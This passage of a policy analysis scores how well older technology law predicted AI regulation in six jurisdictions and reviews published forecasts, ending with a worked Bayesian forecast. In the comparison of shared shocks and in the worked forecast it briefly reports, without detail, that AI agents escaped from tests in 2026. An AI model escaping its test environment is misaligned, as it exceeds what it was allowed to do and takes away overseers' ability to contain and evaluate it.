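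The group's outline of 18 November says that some companies refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The outline does not name them. If they were foreign developers, the refusals would show a weakness of administrative guidance, which works best on companies that need a ministry's goodwill.

The outline keeps guidance and existing law for most AI. Binding duties would apply only to highly capable AI, and only to risks such as cyberattacks, terrorism with biological or nuclear weapons, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption. Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents. The duties would also cover foreign companies with enough users in Japan. A company that only built a product on someone else's model would probably not have these duties.

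Officials consulted six companies before writing the outline. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers, while Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release. The outline includes several points that companies had raised, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding duplicate reports. Industry therefore helped shape the binding rules, much as it helps shape guidelines.

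The government's AI strategy panel presented its own outline on 27 November. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) says officials could make recommendations, issue orders and punish companies that disobeyed them. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports maximum penalties of 100 million yen for companies and a year in prison for individuals.

The personal information law has set the same maximums for defying an order since 2020. It also follows the same procedure, with a recommendation first, then an order, and a penalty only for disobeying the order. Other Japanese laws use similar sums and steps, so the match suggests a general drafting habit more than borrowing from one law. The outline of 18 November gave no amounts, and the figures could still change before the bill reaches parliament.

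The idea of singling out capable models probably came from abroad. The working group's papers compare the training-compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's law. Three of the group's seven members had helped write 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues' *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), which reviewed foreign rules and then discussed whether frontier models needed binding law.

Older Japanese law was a good guide to how the penalties would work, but not to when they would come. For personal data, 31 years passed between the trade ministry's guidelines and fines of this size. For AI, the government proposed the same fines seven years after adopting its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019.

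### Few developers and a wish for investment

Japan has few companies that could build a frontier model, and it wants foreign ones to invest. Watanabe (2025), in *AIの現状と課題*, attributes the country's lag in AI development partly to too little investment, talent and training data. A government in that position might avoid imposing penalties whatever its older laws were. The UK, which also relies on voluntary cooperation, offers some support for this.

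The EU also has few frontier developers, yet it wrote binding rules for models. The comparison is not decisive, because the EU's larger market gives it more bargaining power, but a shortage of developers does not force a government to rely on guidance. Wanting investment does not force it to either, since that led Japan to pass binding statutes on regenerative medicine. Japanese ministries also relied on guidelines for mobile carriers, a domestic industry that was in no danger of moving abroad.

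The economic explanation could account for both Japan's leniency in 2025 and the penalties proposed a year later, even though Japan was no less keen on investment in November 2026. Tuoi Tre News says that the bill is apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, and rules that fall mainly on American companies cost Japanese industry little. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, had asked for the rules to cover foreign services so that domestic companies would not carry the burden alone.

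Economic interests are probably enough to explain why the 2025 Act had no penalties. They do not explain the headquarters, the division of work among ministries or the sequence of recommendation and order, all of which have precedents in older law. Economic interests and older law both predicted a lenient approach, so Japan's leniency is only weak evidence that it inherited that approach from older law.

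### Scoring Japan

| Feature | Position in December 2026 | Prediction from guidance-based regimes | Score | Prediction from regenerative medicine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Guidelines and a promotion law without penalties | Guidance, later a statute that sets goals | 1 | Binding statutes | ½ |
| Target | Both models and uses | Uses | ½ | The technology itself | ½ |
| Timing | Guidance at every stage, inquiries after harm | After harm | ½ | Before use | ½ |
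| Who decides | Ministries and regulators in their own fields | Ministries and regulators in their own fields | 1 | The health ministry | 0 |
| Power to stop | No | No | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 1½ |

The guidance-based regimes score 4 out of 5. The point for power to stop is the most doubtful. Product-safety law allows recalls, so a forecaster who gave it more weight would have expected such a power and scored 3.

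The score could soon fall. If parliament passed the bill as outlined, the law would impose binding duties, apply them to capable AI regardless of its use, and probably give the central government a larger role. The score would then be 2½, or 1½ if officials could also order a company to suspend a model, which the outline doesn't specify.

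## What carried over and what did not, across all the cases

Older technology rules predicted about two-thirds of what the five jurisdictions had done about AI by December 2026 (23½ of 35 points). The table pools the seven cases. Most rows use the older law that a forecaster in 2020 had the best reason to prefer. The row for the June order instead uses the four regimes that failed to predict it.

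| Case | Older law used | Legal form | Target | Timing | Who decides | Power to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Product safety | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4½ |
| EU, general-purpose models | Product safety | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| US, legislation | Privacy, telecoms, product safety | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| US, June 2026 order | The same, plus biotechnology | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
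| UK | Finance and other sectors | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| China | Internet law | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4½ |
| Japan | Guidance on data and telecoms | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total out of 7** | | 5½ | 2½ | 5 | 4½ | 6 | 23½ |
| Without EU high-risk AI, out of 6 | | 4½ | 1½ | 4 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| Expected from guessing, out of 7 | | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | – | 3.5 | – |

Predictions based on older law earned 67% of the points, or 63% without the EU's high-risk rules, which mostly do not concern frontier AI. On the four features with a fixed set of answers, these predictions earned 19 of 28 points, while guessing would have earned about 12.8.

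The total depends heavily on which older law the forecaster picks. Using the lowest-scoring law from the earlier comparisons in each case gives 18½ points, and using the highest-scoring gives 28½. To reach the higher total, a forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose genetic-modification law for the EU's model rules and export controls for the American order, which few would have done.

### The four prior regimes

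The next table gives each regime's total in the cases where it has a score. The US cases have one joint score for several regimes, and China's internet rules count as telecoms law.

| Prior regime | EU high-risk | EU models | US legislation | US order | UK | China | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | – | – | 3½ | ½ | 1½ | – | 4 | 9½ of 20 |
| Product safety | 4½ | 3 | 3½ | ½ | 1½ | – | 3 | 16 of 30 |
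| Telecoms | – | – | 3½ | ½ | 1 | 4½ | 4 | 13½ of 25 |
| Biotechnology | – | 4½ | – | ½ | 1 | – | 1½ | 7½ of 20 |

Data protection, product safety and telecoms each earned about half of their possible points. Without the EU's high-risk rules, product safety drops to 11½ of 25, and the other totals stay the same. Biotechnology scored lowest overall but highest on the EU's model rules. Only the June order, the UK and Japan have scores for all four regimes. Across those three cases, data protection earned 6 points out of 15, telecoms 5½, product safety 5 and biotechnology 3. No single type of older law predicted well in every case, and the best predictor in the UK was financial regulation, which is not one of the four.

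### Two simpler predictions

A forecaster could ignore history and predict that every jurisdiction will do what most do. They would then predict a statute that covers models, applies before release, leaves decisions to existing regulators in their own fields and includes a power to stop a model.

| Feature | Older law | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 5½ | 3½ |
| Target | 2½ | 4½ |
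| Timing | 5 | 5 |
| Who decides | 4½ | 3 |
| Power to stop | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 23½ | 20 |

Predictions based on older law score 3½ points higher than guessing the most common answer, or 2½ points higher without the high-risk rules. The margin is small, but the comparison unfairly favors guessing, because nobody in 2020 knew what the most common answers would be.

The other simple prediction is that strictness depends on whether leading developers are based in the jurisdiction. It covers only when governments act and whether they can stop a model. If governments go easy on their own developers, the US and China should act only after harm and have no power to stop a model, while the EU, UK and Japan should act before harm and have that power. This version scores 7 out of 14, the same as guessing, while predictions from older law score 11. The reverse version, that only governments with developers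 at home can be strict, also scores 7. Counting the UK as a home of leading developers, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, raises the first version's score only to 8.

CERRE expects countries without leading developers to favour soft law, since the companies they would regulate are mostly foreign. The UK and Japan fit this expectation, but the EU does not. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found some signs of the opposite pattern. The jurisdictions they studied host no frontier developer and include the EU, UK, Japan and South Korea. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted some of the most demanding bills, while places with larger AI industries preferred voluntary measures. None of the four bills had passed, and the study does not establish whether a larger industry leads to weaker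 rules.

### Changing the doubtful scores

All these scores are judgements, and four of them are especially doubtful:

- The EU's high-risk rules got a full point for target, although product law did not predict that they would cover hiring and education.
- The EU's model rules got a full point for timing, although developers need no outside check before release.
- China got a full point for legal form, although guidance covers the gravest dangers.
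- Japan got a full point for power to stop, although its product law allows recalls.

Subtracting half a point from each of the first three and a whole point from Japan lowers the total to 21, which leaves older law only one point ahead of the most common answers.

The ranking of the features mostly does not hold up either. Legal form and power to stop both score 5, and timing and who decides both score 4½. Changing only Japan's score puts legal form first. Only target keeps its place, finishing last by a wide margin in every version.

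The date affects the total as much as the doubtful scores do. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act and Japan had passed its bill as outlined, the original total would have been 19½.

### Which features carried over

Predictions based on earlier technology rules beat guessing by more for legal form than for any other feature. Constitutional limits, which change slowly, and drafting templates both help explain this. The EU legislates through its power over the single market, and Chinese officials can issue administrative rules without waiting for the legislature. The scores do not show that the choice of agency also carried over more often than timing, strictness or power to stop, though there were good reasons to expect it. Agencies change slowly too, whereas a government can decide afresh for each technology how early to act and what to forbid.

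Power to stop scored highest, contrary to what this reasoning suggests. Three of its six points were easy to earn because they required no government action: the American state laws, the UK and Japan gave nobody the power to stop a model, as older law predicted. In the EU and China, the power was already part of the template they reused. Regulators could sometimes use existing powers without any new law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month.

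The score is also a weak guide to whether anyone could stop a system in practice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. It also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In incidents involving physical harm or AI agents, the missing element was usually the technical means to stop the system, which a legal power alone does not provide.

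Older law predicted timing less well than its 5 points suggest. Four of the seven cases fall between "before release" and "after harm", so any prediction would have earned half a point in each. Older law was right in the three clear cases, the two EU ones and China.

The choice of agency carried over less than expected because the EU and US central executives took over decisions about models. All 2½ points were lost in cases where the European Commission or the US Commerce Department took over. Elsewhere, agencies with staff and existing powers kept the work. Schwab and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. Of the 144 bodies they identified, 113 existed before they took on AI. More than half of these older bodies can enforce rules, compared with four of the 31 created for AI, one of which exists only in a Kenyan bill. This is good evidence that enforcement powers stay with old institutions,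 but weaker evidence that AI is special, because governments give most new tasks to bodies they already have.

Older law failed most clearly at predicting what AI rules would target. In the four cases with a clear answer, it correctly predicted only the high-risk rules. Neither privacy law nor product law has an equivalent of a model that thousands of companies build on. The choice of cases explains part of this failure, because a search for rules on frontier AI will find rules about models. In the broader sample, Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea tie a duty to a property of the model itself. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern uses of AI and 24 concern what a system can do. A forecaster who expected most countries to keep regulating uses would therefore have been right.

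Countries that reuse old institutions also inherit their limits. Several route reports of AI incidents through older systems for cyberattacks, financial crime or data breaches. Even a serious model failure may trigger no report if it causes no breach, outage or suspicious payment.

Maximum fines give a rough idea of strictness, which the five features do not measure. The EU's maximum fines for most AI breaches, and those reportedly planned in Japan, are close to the maximums in their privacy laws. South Korea's maximum AI fine is far lower than its maximum privacy fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the privacy maximum as 3% of related turnover, which can mean millions of dollars for a large company. The AI law sets a maximum of 30 million won, about $20,000.

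### The same country before and after a shock

Comparing a country before and after a shock holds its older law roughly constant. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU started to regulate models and had the Commission supervise them, but the legal form, the timing and the power to stop a model still matched product law. In the US, an executive order of early June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing for new models, yet by 12 June Anthropic needed a licence. American law had not changed, so only the events of June can explain the reversal.

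The summer of 2026 also allows a comparison between countries, because all five governments learned at about the same time that models could find serious software flaws and that agents had escaped from tests. Their responses differed:

- The US used a private export-control letter.
- The EU sent requests for information modelled on its competition procedure.
- The UK published best practice and considered additions to a bill on cybersecurity.
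- China proposed new export controls.
- Japan outlined penalties for companies that disobey an order, as in its privacy law.

A shared shock can explain why they all acted within six months, but older law better explains why they chose such different tools. The comparison is imperfect, since the US government had jurisdiction over the companies involved and may have had intelligence that the others lacked.

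### Similar laws, different industries

The EU and UK offer the hardest test of the idea that earlier technology rules shape AI governance. At the end of 2020 they had almost the same laws on personal data and product safety. Those EU-derived laws predicted much of the AI Act, but scored only 1½ out of 5 for predicting the UK's approach. Differences between their AI industries cannot easily explain this, because neither has an independent company at the frontier. Market size, Brexit and the UK's wish to keep American cooperation are better explanations. The UK's tradition of sector regulation also predates its AI policy and predicted it well, but relying on that tradition shows how easily one can find another precedent when the first fails to predict the outcome.

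EU governments shared European law but had different industries. France, Germany and Italy all resisted binding rules for models. France and Germany had developers to protect, but Italy had none comparable, so protecting industry was at most part of the reason.

American states share federal law, so comparing them helps test whether hosting AI developers makes a government lenient. California was the first state to regulate leading developers even though most of the country's are based there, which suggests that hosting them does not make a government lenient. Industry still had some influence, since it helped persuade Governor Newsom to veto the stricter bill.

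Public opinion doesn't explain the differences any better. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies that differed in their aims, who would run them, and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, whose governments took three different approaches. In China, which requires approval before launch, the preference was too weak to rule out chance. The survey took place in December 2025, after governments had made many of these rules, and did not include Japan.

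### South Korea as an outside check

South Korea was not one of the original cases, so it offers a test of the pattern. In December 2024 it became the first jurisdiction outside the EU to pass a comprehensive AI law, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, education and hiring, and requires foreign providers to appoint a local representative. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that the Act merged 19 bills and, unlike the EU's law, bans no uses of AI outright.

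| Feature | Prediction from older Korean law | AI Basic Act | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A framework statute with detailed decrees | The same | 1 |
| Target | Uses of data, and online services | High-impact uses and some powerful models | ½ |
| Timing | Mostly during use or after a breach | Risk assessments, then orders after a violation | ½ |
| Who decides | The science ministry or the data protection commission | The science ministry | ½ |
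| Power to stop | Yes | Yes, the minister can order a company to stop a violation | 1 |

Older Korean law scores 3½ out of 5, close to the average of the seven cases. Legal form and power to stop again scored highest. The point for power to stop comes partly from a 2020 law that provides for the emergency shutdown of "intelligent information" services. That law was already partly about AI, so a strict reading of the test might exclude it.

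Korea also copied some of the Act from abroad. High-impact AI closely resembles the EU's high-risk category, and the compute threshold of 10^26 operations is the one in Biden's executive order and California's law. But Korea uses the number more narrowly. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk before the extra duties apply. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall below Korea's threshold for these duties.

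Japan is the natural comparison for Korea, because both countries lack a frontier developer and often use statutes to promote new technologies. A forecaster who treated them alike would have expected a Korean law without penalties, though Korea's stricter privacy law was a reason to expect a firmer one. The gap between the two countries was small in practice in 2026, because Korea had suspended fines and put guidance ahead of punishment in the Act's first year, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. In ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), a lawyer complained that it was still unclear which companies had which duties.

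Korean lawmakers also responded to more capable models. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Others would loosen the rules, for example by exempting simple AI photo edits from labelling.

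### Statistical evidence

No cross-country statistical study appears to examine what predicts AI legislation, let alone test the effect of older technology laws. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) counts how often certain policy elements appear in each year's national strategies. These counts can show whether the strategies, which are not laws, are becoming more alike, but not why. *AI regulation and policy pathways in China, European Union, and the USA* (Deshpande, 2026) compares three of the five jurisdictions using documents and earlier research, without a statistical test.

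The closest evidence comes from American states. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) studied 385 AI bills using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. States that introduced many bills tended to lean Democratic and have younger populations, or to have high incomes and a Democratic governor. Republican-leaning states introduced few, as did states with older and poorer populations. The study counted bills introduced, most of which never become law, and did not test whether a state's older laws mattered.

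Pham and colleagues traced how wording spreads among 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions, as described in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). Applying the same method to older privacy bills would show how much of the newer bills' wording came from them, which could help test whether legislators reuse old templates.

Denford and colleagues note that the same divide between states appears in environmental regulation, health technology and digital privacy. This weakens the case for regulatory inheritance, because wealth and party politics could have produced both the older laws and the AI bills without one leading to the other. The most informative states are those whose politics changed between the older laws and the AI bills. Virginia passed a general privacy law in 2021 under a Democratic governor. In March 2025 his Republican successor, Glenn Youngkin,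 vetoed a bill on high-risk AI.

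## Where forecasts from past regulation went wrong, and how to use them

Comparing older technology rules with what governments did about AI shows what a forecaster could have predicted. Judging how well people actually predicted it requires forecasts they published before the outcome. Few of these date from before 2022. Most later ones come from forecasting platforms, where many people assign probabilities to yes-or-no questions, sometimes by betting real or play money.

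### Would the AI Act spread as the GDPR did?

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for a "GDPR for AI". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined whether the AI Act would spread like the GDPR. It distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. It tentatively judged both likely for parts of the Act.

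A *de facto* effect depends on the cost of making two versions of a product. If a rule affects an early stage of development, such as how a company manages risk, making a separate version for other markets means running two development processes, so it is often cheaper to sell the European version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

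That part of the forecast remains untested, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. There is a little evidence on general-purpose models. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, and only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. But privacy policies are an unlikely place to find the Act's effects. The American developers that signed the EU's code of practice may have changed their safety testing without mentioning it there.

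The *de jure* forecast was correct as worded, since it required only that other jurisdictions adopt some rules inspired by the EU, as South Korea did. But the Act has not spread as widely as the GDPR. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed to two laws in Peru and found similar frameworks being prepared only in Canada and Brazil.

The GDPR spread partly because the EU rewarded countries for copying it. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Japan adopted extra rules for European data, and the EU recognised its protection as adequate in January 2019. The AI Act offers no such reward, and a Brazilian company must meet its requirements to sell in the EU whatever Brazilian law says. Siegmann and Anderljung expected governments to copy the Act to avoid friction in trade, but a country with no AI law causes little friction.

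*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* gives other reasons to doubt the comparison. The GDPR built on established privacy law, while regulators are much less certain about the risks of AI. The AI Act is also largely procedural and leaves many details open, so other countries have less to copy. The article predicts that governments will try different rules and borrow selectively from each other. The way governments have borrowed compute thresholds fits this better than a one-way flow of rules from Brussels, but the theory is hard to refute because it allows for rules that converge and rules that stay different.

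Siegmann and Anderljung did well on several other points. They thought negotiators might add duties for foundation models and might need another one to two years to finish the Act. Finishing it took another 22 months. They also expected American legislation to be no stricter than the EU's, which was still true in December 2026.

### Forecasts about American politics

In September 2024, forecasters tried to predict whether Governor Newsom would veto California's SB 1047. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* questioned the high estimates because the base rate for vetoes was only about 15%. On 20 September, the prediction market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* on Manifold put the chance of a veto at 77%. Newsom vetoed the bill nine days later.

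The Brier score measures such errors by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Manifold's forecast scores (1 − 0.77)², or about 0.05. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and the base rate scores 0.72. The base rate failed because it covers every bill that reaches the governor, including many that nobody opposes. Better clues in the same post included Newsom's national ambitions and opposition from large technology companies.

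Forecasts that Congress would not act have done well. Forecasters answering the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI in 2025* put the final probability at 1%, and no qualifying law passed. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* correctly predicted that an attempt to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defence bill would fail. Traders in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave preemption a 38% chance in November 2025 and 24% by March 2026. With less than a month left, Congress had not passed it.

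One partly successful forecast looked beyond Congress to the president. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews its 2025 prediction that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The forecasters reasoned that the administration still wanted to override state AI laws, even though the Senate's 99–1 vote had blocked an attempt to do so through legislation. Trump signed an order within two months of the prediction, but it did not ban the laws outright, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

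Many people also expected the Trump administration to leave AI developers alone. In April 2026, *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* (Loring and Ramsden, 2026) described a consistent worldwide retreat from AI regulation. Two months later, the Commerce Department's export-control order led Anthropic to take two models offline. Several betting questions would have missed this even if their prices had been perfectly accurate. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) opened after the order and expressly excluded it, counting only a new statute or a final published rule. Under such terms, a trader could win a bet against regulation even if the government took a model off the market.

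### Timetables in Brussels and Beijing

Forecasters judged the final steps of the AI Act's passage well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's final estimate for *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021) was 30 May 2024, and the Council approved the Act on 21 May. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (Beck, Aldred and Morrison, 2023) covered the Act's most surprising addition, and the crowd finished at 99% for the right answer. But that question dates from October 2023, four months after Parliament had proposed such rules. The crowd on Good Judgment Open (2023) gave the Act only a 16% chance of appearing in the EU's official journal before 25 May 2024, and it appeared on 12 July.

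No forecasting platform appears to have run a prominent question on whether the EU would delay the high-risk duties. The closest thing to a published forecast was the date in the Act, 2 August 2026. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* describes that deadline as clear until the Commission proposed changing it in November 2025. A forecast of delay made then would have come true only days before that deadline.

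*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in mid-2024. They agreed that the future of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on a law's scope or technical details. They gave no probability or date, and only a few of them worked in industry, but delays to the standards soon supported their judgement.

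Among published sources, the expectation that China would pass a general AI law early came mainly from its government. The State Council planned in 2023 to submit a draft law and repeated the plan in 2024, so anyone who read the plans literally could reasonably have expected a law by 2025. China had not passed one by December 2026.

The probabilities in this table refer to the event in the first column. "Final" means the last forecast before the question closed.

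| Event | Forecast | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 77% | September 2024 | Happened |
| EU publishes the AI Act before 25 May 2024 | 16% | Final | Did not happen |
| AI Act regulates foundation models | 99% | Final | Happened |
| Federal law regulates AI in 2025 | 1% | Final | Did not happen |
| Federal law preempts state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | 38%, then 24% | November 2025, March 2026 | No law |
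| Federal law or final rule covers models like Mythos in 2026 | 35% | June 2026 | No law |
| Federal AI safety law by the end of 2026 | 30%, then 13% | 18 and 30 May 2026 | No law |
| EU enforces the AI Act against a frontier developer in 2026 | 63% | May 2026 | Information requests, no formal proceedings |

The closed questions make forecasters look better than they were, because crowds usually know a great deal by a question's last day. Prices for the open questions are also rough. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* reported that traders on the betting site Polymarket had only about $1,900 on offer when the price was 30%, so small bets could move it. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reported 13% twelve days later. The three open American questions all depend largely on Congress, so three "no" results would be closer to one piece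 of evidence than to three.

### Five kinds of error

Politicians who hoped for a "GDPR for AI" chose the wrong precedent, because product-safety law shaped most of the AI Act. Before the Act's adoption, Almada and Radu (2024) argued in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the product-safety model could weaken the EU's influence. As *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* summarises their case, product rules protect fundamental rights poorly, so even a successful AI Act could spread an approach that undermines the EU's own aim. Siegmann and Anderljung were more careful and studied data protection, product liability and product safety separately.

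People who expected China to pass an AI law quickly overlooked a conflict between precedents. China adopted general laws on data security and personal information in 2021, each within about a year of publishing a draft, but it regulated the internet through narrower rules for about 16 years before adopting the Cybersecurity Law. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 thought the data laws implied a 70% chance of an AI law by 2025 and the internet precedent implied 10%. If the forecaster trusted both equally, the forecast should have been 40% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%). Relying on either precedent alone would have made the forecast far too confident.

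Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about American legislation was correct, but it misleads readers who judge how strict a government is by whether it has a detailed statute. The EU had such a statute, with powers to withdraw models, and the US had no comparable federal law. Yet by December 2026 only the US government had forced a frontier developer to take a model offline, and it did so with a letter. A statute often limits officials as well as empowering them, because it sets out procedures and rights of appeal, so an older power with vague limits can be harsher in practice.

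Traders on Manifold gave a 63% chance of EU enforcement in 2026, which would include actions such as a binding order to withdraw or correct a system. They may have confused passing a law with enforcing it. They were right that enforcement could begin in August, as the law firm Reed Smith confirms, but they probably underestimated the time a small office needs to collect information before it acts. The forecast could still come true if the Commission opens proceedings in December.

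Failing to anticipate shocks is the hardest error to avoid. An automated trader commenting on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* estimated a 12% chance for 2026, because Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and was trying to override state laws. In May the White House said it was studying a system for vetting new models, and the same trader then estimated 45%. The trader had originally described the administration's record accurately but had not allowed for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April.

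Nobody could have predicted Mythos from older law, but forecasters can allow for shocks in general. ChatGPT in 2022 and the events of 2026 were two large shocks in about five years, or 0.4 a year. If shocks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 13 months is 1 − *e*^(−0.4 × 13/12), or about 35%. This estimate rests on a poor sample of two events picked with hindsight, but it is a better starting assumption than zero.

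### A worked forecast

The question is whether Congress will enact a law by 31 December 2027 that expressly gives a federal agency or its head the power to block the release of a frontier model. An export-control letter under the 2018 act does not count, and neither does a law that leaves the decision entirely to a court. All the inputs below are illustrative.

The first input is the base rate at which bills become law, which is only about 2%. Rushdi and Akengin found that AI bills in Congress typically stall in subcommittees. In February 2026, a tracker of selected AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted, the law on intimate images.

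Leading bills pass more often than the average bill. Of ten prominent technology bills from 2018 to 2025, three passed: the 2018 law on websites that facilitate sex trafficking, the 2024 law on TikTok's ownership and the 2025 law on intimate images. Seven failed: two on privacy, two on children's safety online, two on competition and one on child abuse material. That is a 30% pass rate, but a different selection of bills could give a different rate, and each law that passed dealt with only one kind of content or app. There were also only about 13 months left to pass a bill, while many of those ten had two years. A starting estimate of 10% therefore seems reasonable.

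The forecaster next converts this probability to odds, which are the chance that the law passes divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each body of evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the law will pass, divided by the probability of seeing it if the law won't.

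The example uses a ratio of 0.5 for inheritance because American law has no tradition of approving software before release, and privacy bills repeatedly failed over preemption. Legal form was also one of the features that older rules predicted best. A much lower ratio would count the failed privacy bills twice, because the base rate already includes them.

The events of 2026 get a ratio of 5. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One has a Republican sponsor. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, will find these bills easier to support because none would override stronger state laws, now that the revised FRONTIER Act has dropped its provision to do so.

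The same change removes what many Republicans and companies wanted from a federal law. A bill also still needs 60 votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature. Voluntary measures could reduce some of the pressure too. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including one to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Without these obstacles, a ratio well above 5 would be defensible.

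| Step | Multiply by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 0.11 | 10% |
| Inheritance | 0.5 | 0.056 | 5% |
| Events of 2026 | 5 | 0.28 | 22% |

The answer is about 22%, but it depends heavily on the inputs. Each of the first three rows below changes one input and keeps the others as above.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 12% | 20% | 38% |
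| Ratio for inheritance | 0.25 | 12% | 1 | 36% |
| Ratio for the events of 2026 | 2 | 10% | 10 | 36% |
| All three together | As above | 3% | As above | 71% |

If we ignore older law entirely by setting the ratio for inheritance to 1, the forecast rises from 22% to 36%. It therefore depends on history, but no more than it depends on a guess about how much the events of 2026 changed Congress.

Counting those events separately would be a mistake, because the new bills are partly a response to the other events and so are not independent evidence. Counting them separately, with a ratio of 3 each for the June order, the escapes from testing and the bills, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the forecast to 60%.

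We can also check the result by estimating the bill's chances at each stage. Suppose the House has a 60% chance of passing a bill in time and, if it does, the Senate has a 45% chance of agreeing. Suppose the final text then has an 80% chance of keeping the agency's power, and there is a 70% chance that Trump signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Multiplying these gives about 15%. The two methods share some assumptions, so their rough agreement adds only a little confidence. A forecast of 15% to 25% seems sensible, and a Republican sponsor in the Senate or public support from Trump should raise it considerably.

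Forecasts should separate the date such a law passes from the date the government could use it. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in December 2027, those measures would apply from about June 2029, barring delays.

### A procedure for using past regulation

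1. Write down the exact event and deadline. Decide whether an executive order, a private letter or a voluntary promise would count.
2. List several older regimes and what each one predicts before deciding which fits best. Where they disagree, divide the probability between them.
3. Forecast the features separately. Older law deserves more trust on legal form than on whether rules will target models or uses.
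4. Search for dormant powers, meaning existing legal powers that officials rarely use or have never applied to AI.
5. Start from a base rate for similar proposals, then adjust it once for each independent body of evidence.
6. Give separate probabilities for a law's passage, its start date and its first use. Check whether the standards, staff and budget exist.
7. Leave room for a shock, and say in advance what news would change the forecast.
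8. Keep the forecast and score it when the outcome is known.

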